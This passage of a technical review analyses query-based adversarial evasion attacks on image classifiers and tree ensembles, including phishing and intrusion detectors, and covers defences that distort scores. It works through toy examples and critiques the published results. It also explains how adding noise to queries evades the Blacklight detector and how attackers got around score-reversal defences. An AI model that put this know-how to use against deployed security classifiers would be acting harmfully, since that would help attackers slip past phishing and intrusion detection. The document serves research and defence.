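| HopSkipJump | 91.2% | 99.7% | 19.9% |
| RayS | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

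RayS's successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 574 queries on average. Chen and Gu acknowledge that the comparison favours RayS, since the other three attacks were designed for ℓ2. More surprisingly, they found that one network trained to resist attacks kept 72.8% accuracy under a standard gradient attack but only 44.5% under RayS, so the label-only attack exposed weaknesses that an attack with full access had missed.

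RayS still runs a binary search whenever a flip helps. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing two flips at the same distance. If only one changes the label at that distance, it is the better flip, and the attacker keeps it without finding its exact boundary distance. If both change the label, the attacker tries a smaller distance, and if both then fail, a larger one. Suppose two flips give directions with boundary distances of 0.28 and 0.34, and the current best is 0.4. Both succeed at 0.4, both fail at 0.2, and only the first succeeds at 0.3, so the comparison takes six queries. Measuring both distances to within 0.001 would take nine queries each. A refined version chooses the shared distance using the distribution of boundary distances and needs four queries per pair on average.

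*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) introduces DPAttack, which changes the starting direction that RayS and ADBA set to all +1s. DPAttack splits the image into small blocks and computes how strongly each spatial frequency varies across them. It then generates noise with the same frequency profile and keeps only the signs. Choosing this direction takes no queries, and on ResNet-50 the boundary was on average 0.078 away along it, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise. The attack then flips runs of neighbouring pixels that share a sign, whereas RayS cuts the image into equal blocks regardless of the sign pattern.

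DPAttack's advantage over ADBA and RayS is greatest when the query budget is very small. With at most 50 queries on ResNet-50 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images, ADBA on 22.5% and RayS on 16.5%. With 1,000 queries the figures were 97.5%, 93.5% and 89.5%, and with 5,000 all three reached 100%. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, DPAttack succeeded on every test image, using about 20 queries on average, while ADBA succeeded on 53%.

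An attack that uses few queries can still be detected if those queries look alike. Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight, a defence that flags series of nearly identical inputs. It detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA every time, after two to nine queries on average, and the basic version of DPAttack in about three quarters of cases. When they added random noise to each DPAttack query, Blacklight detected none of the attacks, and DPAttack still succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries.

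### Tests on trees

Almost all of these savings were measured on image networks. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) lists seven label-only attacks that appeared between March 2019 and February 2021 and compares results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Cheng and colleagues also tested Sign-OPT only on image networks, although Zhang and colleagues later ran both Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump on boosted trees. Rossi's breast cancer test also included HopSkipJump.

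Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a model that set each MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 by comparing it with a threshold, then passed the result to a random forest with scikit-learn's default settings. With a threshold of 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 perturbation of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. The estimate of the normal is thus useful even when the model has no gradient.

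With a threshold of 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within a distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of extreme vulnerability, but it reflects the threshold more than the forest. Raising all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an ℓ2 size of only 2.8, so an attacker can turn the entire background white and erase the digit within a distance of 3. Over 91% of MNIST pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so even at a threshold of 0.5, the measured distance depends mainly on how many pixels the attacker has to push across the threshold.

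The papers on RayS, ADBA and DPAttack test only image models, and there is reason to doubt that their query savings carry over to tabular data. Flipping blocks works because neighbouring pixels tend to push the prediction in the same direction, but the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary. DPAttack's starting direction depends on the frequency content of an image, which tabular data doesn't have. Liu and colleagues prove that RayS-style flipping approximates the sign of the loss gradient, but tree ensembles have no useful gradient, so the proof gives no guarantee for them.

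Searching only along sign vectors can also miss an adversarial example completely. Suppose tree B in the toy ensemble returned +1 for feature 2 in (−1, 1] instead of (1, 2]. Raising feature 1 to just over 1 and leaving feature 2 at 0 would then flip the label. But a sign vector moves both features up or down by the same amount, so by the time feature 1 has passed 1, feature 2 has left (−1, 1]. All four sign directions miss the positive box, so RayS would find no adversarial example, however many queries it made.

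## Why do direction searches get stuck on tree ensembles?

OPT and its successors try to reduce the boundary distance g(θ) in small steps, but on a tree ensemble g can jump, and it often has a sharp corner exactly where the attacker wants to end up. Cheng and colleagues argue that small steps work for boosted trees because g stays continuous even though the classifier's output jumps. They support this with a plot of g for one boosted model with two features. Elsewhere in the paper they say only that g is "usually" continuous, and this weaker claim is correct.

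### The shape of g on one face

A line from the original input x₀ enters a box through one of its faces, which lies at a threshold η of some feature j. Travelling a distance λ along θ changes feature j by λ·θ_j/‖θ‖. The line reaches the face when this change equals η − x₀_j, where x₀_j is the original value of the feature, so

g(θ) = |η − x₀_j| · ‖θ‖ / |θ_j|.

In the toy ensemble, a line at 30° enters the positive box through its lower edge, where feature 2 equals 1. The formula gives a distance of 1/sin 30° = 2, which matches the earlier measurement.

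The formula is smooth, but it applies only while the line enters through the same face. Its gradient is zero only when θ changes feature j alone. In every other direction, the attacker can shorten the distance by putting more of the movement into feature j, until the line reaches the edge of the face. So g is smooth around the best direction if the nearest adversarial example in ℓ2 changes a single feature, but has a corner or a jump there if that example changes two or more.

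Cheng and colleagues' claim does hold for some ensembles. Suppose a model gives the original label only when both features lie between −1 and 1. Every line from (0, 0) leaves this square exactly once, so g is continuous. The distance to the edge is shortest along the axes, where g is smooth, and longest toward the corners, at 45°.

### A corner at the minimum

In the toy ensemble, the corner is at the minimum of g. When the line's angle φ is between 26.6° and 45°, the line enters the positive box through the lower edge and g equals 1/sin φ. Between 45° and 63.4°, it enters through the left edge and g equals 1/cos φ. The two curves meet at 45°, at a distance of 1.41. At that angle, the first curve is falling and the second is rising, both at a rate of 1.41 per radian.

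The gradient of g does not approach zero near the minimum. For a θ of length 1, its length is at least 1.41 wherever the gradient exists and the line meets the box. OPT's convergence theorem guarantees a small gradient, but no direction has one on this ensemble.

With three features, a corner can also stop the search early. Suppose a third tree makes the positive box require that all three features lie in (1, 2]. The best direction is (1, 1, 1), with a distance of 1.73. An attacker at (1, 1, 1.5) has a distance of 2.06 and needs to raise features 1 and 2 together. But following the gradient on the face of feature 1 means raising feature 1 and lowering the other two. The line then reaches the threshold of feature 2 later, so even a very short step increases the distance. The gradient on the face of feature 2 fails in the same way. An attacker with the exact gradient of either face would therefore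 stop here, 19% above the minimum.

OPT's random nudges help here. Some give the gradient for feature 1's face and others for feature 2's, and the average of these gradients raises both features. This works only if the nudges reach across the corner and there are enough of them to sample every face that meets there.

### Jumps and short crossings

At 26.6°, the line from (0, 0) passes through (2, 1), the right end of the positive box's lower edge. Just above this angle, g is 2.24. Just below it, the line misses the box and g is infinite. The same happens in mirror image at 63.4°. In an ensemble with more misclassified boxes, g may instead jump to a larger finite value, because the line hits another box farther out. Even OPT's weaker convergence bound, which allows g to have corners, doesn't cover such jumps.

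A jump can also waste queries. Suppose OPT is at 27° and changes the direction to 26.5°. It queries the new direction at the old distance, gets the original label and raises the distance by 1% at a time, looking for a boundary that doesn't exist in that direction. Reaching ten times the old distance takes about 230 queries. For images, Cheng and colleagues limit the search to the permitted range of pixel values. An attacker with tabular data may have to choose a limit.

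Only about 10% of random directions reach the toy box. If a box requires changes to k features, a direction can reach it only if all k changes have the right sign, which is true of at most one random direction in 2^k. For k = 10, that is at most one in 1,024, and the changes must also be in the right proportions.

A search can miss a box even when its direction passes through it. At 30°, the line is inside the positive box only between distances of 2 and 2.31. A coarse search that uses a step of 0.5 tests the point at 2, which is on the box's excluded lower edge, and then the point at 2.5, which is past the box. The same search finds the box at 32.3°, but misses it in every direction between 26.6° and 30° and in the mirror images of these directions, which together make up nearly a fifth of all directions that reach the box. At 27°, the line is inside the box for a length of only 0.04, so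 a search needs more than 50 queries to be sure of finding it.

Starting from a known adversarial example guarantees that the search finds a decision boundary on the line between that example and the original input. The search may still skip a thin adversarial box closer to the original and report a boundary that is much too far away.

### What signs reveal near a corner

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT need small moves around a point to return a mixture of labels. Near a flat boundary, about half of these moves stay on the misclassified side, however many features there are. At a corner, the wrong label may require several features to be past their thresholds, with each only just past. A move then keeps the wrong label only if none of those features crosses back.

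None of the papers on these attacks quantifies this effect, but a rough estimate is possible. If a random move raises or lowers each of k such features with equal probability, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay past their thresholds is 1/2^k. Out of 200 queries, on average about 100 keep the wrong label when k = 1, 25 when k = 3, six when k = 5 and 0.2 when k = 10. At k = 10, roughly four in five batches of 200 contain no query that keeps the wrong label, so every vector in the average has the same sign and the estimate is a random direction.

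The assumption fits HopSkipJump, whose moves are equally likely to go in any direction. Sign-OPT keeps the distance from the original input fixed, so it can push all k features further only by shrinking its changes to other features. As the attack removes those other changes, useful answers become even rarer than the estimate suggests.

A single binary search leaves the attacker on one face, so k usually starts at 1 and grows as later steps bring more features close to their thresholds. For a white-box attack, Zhang and colleagues counted the trees with a threshold at the current adversarial point. The average was 13.5 out of 300 trees on HIGGS and 374 out of 1,000 on a model that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. These counts probably overstate k, since trees can share a threshold and crossing back over one often changes the sum too little to restore the original label.

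### A trap made of three trees

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three small trees on two features that range from 0 to 25. The leaf values add up to the following sums, with feature 1 running across and feature 2 running upwards. Each range includes its upper end.

| | 0–3 | 3–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20–25** | 7 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 8 |
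| **10–20** | 9 | −1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **5–10** | 7 | −3 | −3 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| **2–5** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| **0–2** | −18 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 25 | 25 |

The original input, (23, 23), is in the top right box and has a positive label. The nearest adversarial example is (20, 23), which lowers feature 1 by 3 and leaves feature 2 unchanged. The attack starts from (3, 2), in the isolated negative box at the bottom left.

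Zhang and colleagues measure distance in ℓ1 and identify two traps, (3, 2) and (10, 10), where a small increase in either feature restores the positive label. From (10, 10), a route along the boundary runs left to (5, 10), up to (5, 20) and into the top row, then right to the best point, (20, 23). But the first leg raises the distance from 26 to 31, so an attack that accepts only improvements never takes it. The white-box attack in the same paper changes one tree's leaf at a time, which lets it jump from (10, 10) to (5, 20), where the distance is 21.

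The trap at (3, 2) catches only attacks that move in short steps. A binary search along the line from (3, 2) to the original finds the negative box around (10, 10) at its second query and ends at about (10, 9.35). HopSkipJump begins with such a search, so it would leave the first trap immediately and move toward the second.

For OPT and Sign-OPT, the second trap is not a local minimum of g. The line from (23, 23) to (10, 10) passes exactly through the corner at (20, 20). If the attacker turns the line even slightly towards the horizontal, it clips the negative boxes in the top row at an ℓ2 distance of about 4.24. The distance to (10, 10) is 18.4, so the turn reduces the true g by more than three quarters.

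Neither attack detects the better solution, because both query the new direction at the old distance of 18.4, where the label is positive again. Sign-OPT records the turn as harmful. OPT searches locally to save queries, so it moves outwards from 18.4 and finds the distant box again, without ever checking near 4.24. At the old distance, no turn of less than 33° in either direction gives a negative label.

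### Starting from many points

A fresh search from the original input would easily escape this trap. About 79 of the 360 degrees around (23, 23) point straight into the negative boxes of the top row, so ten random directions have a 92% chance of including at least one that does, provided the coarse step is small enough not to skip over the crossing. Multiple starts help less when reaching a box requires many precise changes, because almost every random direction misses it.

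Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, measured how much the starting point affects an attack's result on a single MNIST digit. Against a neural network, Sign-OPT's final ℓ2 perturbation ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 across about 400 random starts, while the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack ended between 1.41 and 1.47 in most runs. Against a boosted-tree model, Sign-OPT's final perturbation ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so an unlucky start could make the model look three times as robust as a lucky one. Xiao and colleagues also plot a slice through the boosted model's boundary that has many local minima, although they chose the slice to contain at least two minima.

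Running a complete attack from every start multiplies the number of queries. BOSH spends them more selectively by combining two methods that researchers use to tune the settings of machine-learning models. It begins with a pool of, say, 30 directions and repeats three steps:

1. Run the underlying attack, such as OPT or Sign-OPT, for a limited number of iterations on each direction in the pool.
2. Discard the directions with the largest boundary distances, normally the worse half. This is successive halving.
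3. Add new directions that resemble the best ones so far. This is the Bayesian optimisation part.

For the third step, BOSH records every direction it visits, including those it discards. It fits one probability density to the best 20% of these and another to the rest, then draws 100 candidates from the first density. It should keep the candidate with the highest ratio of the first density to the second, since that candidate is the most typical of good directions relative to bad ones. The paper's main text specifies the lowest ratio, but the proof in its appendix requires the highest. The interval between rounds grows, so surviving directions get more time to improve.

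On an MNIST neural network, one run of Sign-OPT reached an average perturbation of 1.07 with about 25,000 queries. A hundred separate starts reduced this to 0.91 but used 2.6 million queries, while BOSH reached 0.91 with 252,000. Halving alone, from 30 starts, reached 0.99 with 161,000 queries, so the resampled directions account for about half of BOSH's improvement over a single run. Xiao and colleagues also observe that the best final direction usually came from resampling rather than from the original pool.

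For boosted trees, they used OPT as the underlying attack:

| | HIGGS: mean ℓ2 | HIGGS: share within 0.15 | MNIST: mean ℓ2 | MNIST: share within 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.169 | 52% | 0.952 | 49% |
| OPT with BOSH | 0.103 | 81% | 0.722 | 79% |

BOSH reduced OPT's average perturbation by 39% on HIGGS and 24% on MNIST. On the MNIST neural network, the reduction was only 13%, which supports Xiao and colleagues' explanation that boosted trees have more local minima. The HIGGS result shows that OPT's earlier average of 0.170 after nearly 30,000 queries was far from the smallest possible.

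The MNIST result is harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues say they used the same models as Cheng and colleagues, who reported 0.551 for OPT. But Xiao and colleagues report 0.952 for OPT, and even their 0.722 for BOSH is worse than the older figure. They don't explain the difference, which could come from the choice of test images, the query budget or the implementation. They also give no query counts for the tree experiments. On the neural network, BOSH used about eleven times as many queries as a single run of OPT, so some of the gain on trees probably comes from a larger query budget.

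Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested plain restarts by running Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump, the score-based attack Cube and their own white-box attack from 1 to 40 starting examples. They kept the smallest perturbation for each of 50 test inputs. More starts could produce smaller perturbations, but running time grew in proportion. The white-box attack found small perturbations from only a few starts, in some cases orders of magnitude faster than the other attacks. In a Delft thesis, Pigmans (2024) also found that the choice of starting points significantly affects attacks on tree ensembles.

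The number of starts also affects comparisons between attacks. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump each had one starting example, while Cube and the white-box attack had 20. This may explain part of why the label-only attacks did worse, since they had only one chance to avoid a bad local minimum.

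## How much does it help the attacker to see scores?

As the toy ensemble showed, a score can reveal progress before the label changes. How much this helps depends on how the attacker uses the scores. Attacks that estimate a slope from them often fail on trees, while attacks that only compare two scores do well.

### Estimating a slope with tiny steps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, took a white-box attack on neural networks and replaced the gradient it needs with finite differences. To estimate the slope along feature i, the attacker queries the model a small step h above and below the feature's current value and computes

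ĝ_i = (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h,

where e_i is the vector that changes only feature i. For an untargeted attack, f is the logarithm of the original class's probability minus the logarithm of the highest other probability. The logarithms help because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class. In all their experiments, h is 0.0001.

Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per feature, or 536,406 queries for Inception-v3, a network that classifies colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. ZOO therefore picks features at random, estimates the slope for those alone and updates them before picking the next batch. It was about as effective as the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack on image networks.

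According to the paper, the method could in principle attack any classifier that returns confidence scores. But on a tree ensemble, such a small step usually stays inside one box, so the estimate is zero. For example, if f is the toy ensemble's sum, a step of 0.01 from (0, 0) leaves f at −3.

A larger step helps if it crosses a threshold that changes the sum. With h = 1.5, the two queries for feature 1 return −1 and −3, and the estimate is 2/3, so the attacker correctly raises the feature. With h = 2.5, the upper query overshoots the interval (1, 2] and the estimate is zero again. The useful step lengths depend on thresholds that the attacker cannot see, and they can differ between features.

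A small step can also work if the input happens to be next to a threshold. If feature 1 is at 0.995, a step of 0.01 crosses the threshold and gives a slope of 100, while a step of 0.1 crosses the same threshold and gives a slope of 10. The sum jumps by 2 both times, so the size of the estimate mostly reflects the step length, and only its sign is useful.

### Averaging over random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimate the slope from random directions that change all features at once. Their method, NES (natural evolutionary strategies), draws n Gaussian vectors u_i, queries a point on either side of the input along each, and computes

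ĝ = 1/(2nσ) · Σ (P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i)) · u_i,

where P is the probability of the class of interest and σ sets the width of the cloud of queries. The attacker chooses n, so the number of queries doesn't have to grow with the number of features.

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the mean score over the cloud. The smoothed score has a gradient even when the model is a step function, so NES can work on trees if the cloud extends beyond the current box. With σ = 1 in the toy ensemble, about 14% of the samples around (0, 0) have feature 1 between 1 and 2, and the smoothed sum rises towards the positive box with a slope of 0.38 along each feature. With σ = 0.3, only about one sample in 2,300 does, and with σ = 0.01 almost none do. NES therefore has the same difficulty as ZOO in choosing a step length, although a wide cloud samples many lengths at once.

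### Comparing scores instead

Random search doesn't need a slope. The attacker changes some features at random, queries the result once, and keeps the change if the score moved in the right direction. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses this scheme on image classifiers. It limits each pixel's change to ε and tracks the margin, which is the original class's score minus the highest other score. In each iteration, the attacker picks a square patch at a random position and shifts each of its colour channels up or down by 2ε. Clipping then leaves the altered pixels exactly ε above or below their original values, except where that would exceed the valid pixel range. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule.

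On several ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. It changes square patches of pixels because convolutional networks process images through small local filters. Columns in a table have no spatial neighbourhoods, so a "square" there is an arbitrary group of columns. The attack's convergence proof covers a variant of it and assumes a smooth objective, which a tree ensemble doesn't have.

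Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, designed a version without squares, the Cube attack, because they needed something fast enough to run while training boosted trees. An iteration has three steps:

1. For each feature independently, draw a change of −2ε, 0 or +2ε. By default, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.
2. Add the changes and clip every feature to within ε of its original value. A feature that moved is now at one edge of its allowed range.
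3. Query the new point and keep it only if the margin y·F(x) has fallen, where F is the ensemble's sum and y is +1 or −1 according to the original label.

Let ε be 1.2 in the toy ensemble. Suppose the first draw raises feature 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged. The point (1.2, 0) has a margin of 1, down from 3, so the attacker keeps it. A later draw that raises feature 2 without lowering feature 1 leads to (1.2, 1.2), where the label flips. The search takes about seven queries on average. An attacker who made the same draws but saw only labels would have no reason to keep (1.2, 0), and would need 16 queries on average if they started from (0, 0) each time.

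The advantage of seeing scores grows quickly with the number of features that have to change. Suppose ten features must each pass a threshold, and a separate tree tests each one. An attacker who sees scores can try moving each feature up and down separately and keep the changes that help, which takes at most 20 queries. The label flips only when all ten changes are right, so an attacker who sees only labels and guesses at random among the 2¹⁰ combinations of directions needs 1,024 queries on average.

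The calculation assumes that the score changes when only some of the features are in the required range. If a single tree returned +1 when both toy features lay in (1, 2] and −1 otherwise, the score would contain no more information than the label. Decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, always satisfy the assumption because each one tests only one feature. Deeper trees can combine several features in one leaf, so the benefit of seeing scores depends on the model.

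Restricting the search to the edges of the allowed range can also make the attack miss changes that would work. With ε = 2.5, the Cube attack tries only the values −2.5, 0 and 2.5 for each toy feature. None of these is between 1 and 2, so the attack fails, even though it succeeds with ε = 1.2. Andriushchenko and Hein acknowledge the restriction but consider such cases unlikely when ε is small. They also computed a certified upper limit on the error that any attack could cause. For many of their models, the Cube attack reached exactly this limit, so no attack could have caused more error on those models. Zhang and colleagues tested how well attacks find the smallest possible change, and Cube usually found smaller changes than label-only attacks did, but these were still well above the minimum.

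### Three attacks on security data

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, preprint, July 2026) compares ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on random forests and XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting library, using four security datasets. One has 48 features for each of 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages. The other three contain network traffic: UNSW-NB15 (43 features), NF-ToN-IoT (10 features) and HIKARI-2021 (83 features), which covers encrypted connections. Rajhans and Khawarev rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacks change each one by at most 0.3.

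They summarise each attack in a robustness index, the mean accuracy over the range of perturbation sizes:

RI = (1/0.3) · ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, for ε from 0 to 0.3.

In practice, they measured the accuracy at ten values of ε and interpolated between them. An index close to the accuracy on unaltered data means the attack had almost no effect. A low index proves that adversarial examples exist within the range, but a high one may only mean the attack was weak.

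| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI: ZOO | RI: HopSkipJump | RI: Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
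| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Square Attack has the lowest index in every row. ZOO uses the same scores as Square Attack, but in seven of the eight rows it does worse than HopSkipJump, which uses only labels. An evaluator who ran only ZOO on the XGBoost phishing model would report an index of 0.980 and conclude that the model was almost immune, but Square Attack lowers the index to 0.362.

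The exception is the UNSW-NB15 forest, for which the preprint gives two figures under ZOO, 0.806 in the main results and 0.949 in a later passage. The higher figure would put HopSkipJump ahead there as well, but the retraining experiment starts from 0.809 for the same model, which supports the lower one.

### Why ZOO fails on XGBoost

Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the failure to much the same problem as in the toy ensemble. Inside a leaf, finite differences are close to zero, so the signs that determine ZOO's next move are effectively random. To check whether too few queries had caused the failure, they gave ZOO more. In one test on the phishing data, raising the share of features that ZOO measured from 12% to 100% left XGBoost's index at 0.970. In another, raising the number of iterations from 20 to 200 left it at 0.920. The forest's index fell slightly in both tests, from 0.957 to 0.926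 in the first and from 0.843 to 0.820 in the second. The second test used only 50 inputs, so the fall of 0.023 amounts to about one extra misclassified input, averaged over the perturbation sizes.

On UNSW-NB15, measuring more features helped against XGBoost, lowering the index from 0.964 to 0.852. This was still far above the 0.299 that Square Attack reached. Extra iterations did not consistently help.

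These tests show that more queries of the same kind don't make ZOO effective. Neither test lengthened the step, so they don't show that finite differences must fail on XGBoost. The toy ensemble suggests that a step close to the maximum allowed change might have crossed enough thresholds to give useful signs. Rajhans and Khawarev did vary the step size of a white-box attack on a neural network, and this lowered the network's index on UNSW-NB15 from 0.776 to 0.674.

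Rajhans and Khawarev also found that ZOO substantially shifted the SHAP values of the XGBoost models, even where it flipped hardly any labels. SHAP values divide a prediction among the features, and analysts use them to judge alerts. In a tree ensemble, they depend only on which side of each threshold the input lies, so they stay constant inside a box. The altered inputs must therefore have left their original boxes, but mostly in directions that didn't lead to another label.

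Rajhans and Khawarev attribute ZOO's greater success against forests to averaging, which makes their output smoother. But a forest is still a step function, and these forests were also deeper than the boosted models. On the phishing data, the forest's trees had up to 12 levels of splits and XGBoost's had up to 6, which allows 4,096 leaves per tree compared with 64. Deeper trees can have more thresholds, which give a finite difference more chances to cross one. The experiments varied model type and depth together, so they can't separate the two explanations. Rajhans and Khawarev also suggest that ZOO works better on forests with fewer features, citing the index of 0.679 with 10 features. But the lowest index for a forest under ZOO is 0.654 on HIKARI-2021, which has the most features of the four datasets.

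### How far to trust the comparison

The three attacks had different query budgets. ZOO used 20 queries per feature plus 20 more for each perturbation size, or 980 on the phishing data and 1,680 on HIKARI-2021. Square Attack used 150. The imbalance favours ZOO, which makes its failure more convincing.

HopSkipJump used too few samples to estimate the boundary's direction well. It ran for eight iterations with 20 samples per estimate, while its designers use 100 in the first iteration and more in later ones. With 20 samples on a flat stretch of boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is typically about 0.77 for 10 features, but only 0.37 for 83. This fits the XGBoost results, where HopSkipJump came within 0.06 of Square Attack on the 10-feature dataset and fell 0.46 short on the 83-feature one. With a normal budget, the label-only attack would probably have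 come closer.

Rajhans and Khawarev used 300 test inputs for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. With 120 inputs, an accuracy of 0.65 has a 95% margin of error of almost 0.09, so the differences of 0.01 to 0.06 between HopSkipJump and Square Attack on the phishing forest and both NF-ToN-IoT models are too small to rank the attacks. The gaps of 0.29 to 0.66 on the UNSW-NB15 models and the XGBoost phishing model are much too large to be sampling error.

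The values in the table come from single runs. Five further runs with different random seeds confirmed the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost, which averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 depending on the dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. The preprint doesn't repeat the comparison between Square Attack and HopSkipJump with other seeds, although it matters most for the value of seeing scores.

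Many of the altered records could not exist. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as taking two or three values. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the largest allowed change is 0.15. Any change makes the value something other than 0 or 1, and even the largest is too small to cross a threshold halfway between them. The successful attacks must therefore have used thresholds close to a recorded value, or features with a wider range, which the preprint also mentions. Network traffic has other constraints. For example, the number of bytes in a connection depends on the number of packets, but the attacks changed each feature independently.

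The index also counts label changes in both directions, although a phisher gains nothing when a harmless page is classified as phishing. These models may therefore be harder to evade in practice than the index indicates. On the other hand, all three attacks were short, and longer ones would have found at least as many adversarial examples. The ranking of attacks on a given model is more trustworthy than any single index value.

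### Retraining on attacked examples

Rajhans and Khawarev also used Square Attack to harden the models. They attacked training examples with the maximum change of 0.3, added altered copies equal to 25% of the original training set, and retrained the models. For XGBoost on the phishing data, the index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while accuracy on unaltered data fell by only 0.001. (The starting value differs slightly from the 0.362 in the table.) Retraining did not help against ZOO, where the index fell from 0.977 to 0.928.

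The other models gained less. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's index under Square Attack rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy at the maximum change was still 0.07. XGBoost gained 0.075 on the same data. The phishing forest's index fell from 0.769 to 0.720, possibly because the added examples were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust.

The large gain on the phishing data comes from testing the model with the same attack used to retrain it. Retraining may have moved the boundary away from the inputs, or it may only have made adversarial examples harder to find within 150 queries. The XGBoost result on UNSW-NB15 is better evidence that retraining hardened the model, because the index also rose by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which was not used in the retraining.

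### Does hiding the score protect the model?

If a model owner returns only labels, attackers can't use ZOO, NES, Square Attack or Cube in their usual form, but they can switch to a label-only method. The security experiments vary widely in how much this weakens the attack. On NF-ToN-IoT, HopSkipJump did almost as well as Square Attack, but on the UNSW-NB15 forest it did much worse, with an index of 0.844 compared with 0.184 for Square Attack. Part of that gap comes from HopSkipJump's small budget. Withholding scores does not remove any adversarial examples, so a more patient label-only attacker might find some that this short attack missed.

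Ilyas and colleagues measured the extra queries on an ImageNet network. They ran targeted attacks with a maximum change of 0.05 per pixel:

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores made this attack take over 200 times as many queries. That figure probably overstates how much hiding scores helps today, because the label-only method dates from 2018, before OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. The figure was also measured on a neural network, so it cannot be applied to trees.

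The label-only method in the last row builds a substitute for the missing score. The attacker adds random noise to the current input many times and measures how often the noisy copies get the target label. In the toy ensemble, suppose the noise shifts each feature by up to 0.5 in either direction. Around (1.1, 1.1), 36% of the noisy copies get a positive label, and around (1.3, 1.3), 64% do. The attacker learns that the second point is further inside the box, but needs many queries per point. Around (0, 0), every copy gets a negative label, so the method still needs a starting point near or beyond the boundary.

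Rounding the scores is a milder measure, and its effect depends on how coarse the rounding is. The toy ensemble's three probabilities are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73. Rounding to one decimal place gives 0.0, 0.3 and 0.7, so the attacker can still see every step of progress. Rounding to whole numbers gives 0, 0 and 1, which reveals only the label.

The scores of real ensembles move in smaller steps. In a boosted model, a change of 0.1 in the sum shifts a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but one of 0.99 by only 0.001. Rounding to two decimal places would usually hide the second change. In a forest of 200 trees, one tree switching its whole vote moves the average by 0.005, which the same rounding hides about half the time. Rounding therefore hinders the attacker most at the start, when the model is confident, and less as the input approaches the boundary. Attackers can change more features at once,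 so that the score moves by more than one rounding step, or also keep changes that leave the rounded score the same.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of rounding on tree ensembles. The closest evidence comes from defences that distort the scores of neural networks. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence, AAA, that alters the scores slightly so that an attacker's progress looks like a setback. AAA kept a CIFAR-10 network at 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack with 2,500 queries, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence.

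The simplest version of AAA divides the margin into intervals and reverses it within each one. With intervals of length 4, it returns 1 for a true margin of 3 and 3 for a true margin of 1. In the toy ensemble, an attacker who moved from (0, 0) to (1.2, 0) would see the reported margin rise from 1 to 3 and undo the move, even though the true margin had fallen. An attacker who knows about the reversal can accept increases instead.

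A later version of the defence replaces the straight reversal with a wave, so neither rule works everywhere. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, got around this defence by switching between the two rules whenever the attack stalled, which reduced the defended network's accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their own defence adds jumps to the returned margin so that the attacker can't tell which rule applies. It needs only the model's scores, so an owner could also apply it to a tree ensemble, though the published tests cover neural networks.

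The defence in Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, would not transfer to trees. It uses the network's derivatives to choose probabilities that point the attacker in the wrong direction, and a tree ensemble has no useful derivatives. These defences all keep the predicted label unchanged so that ordinary users get the same decisions. They therefore do nothing against an attacker who uses only labels, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

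## How do attacks search when features are discrete or of mixed types?

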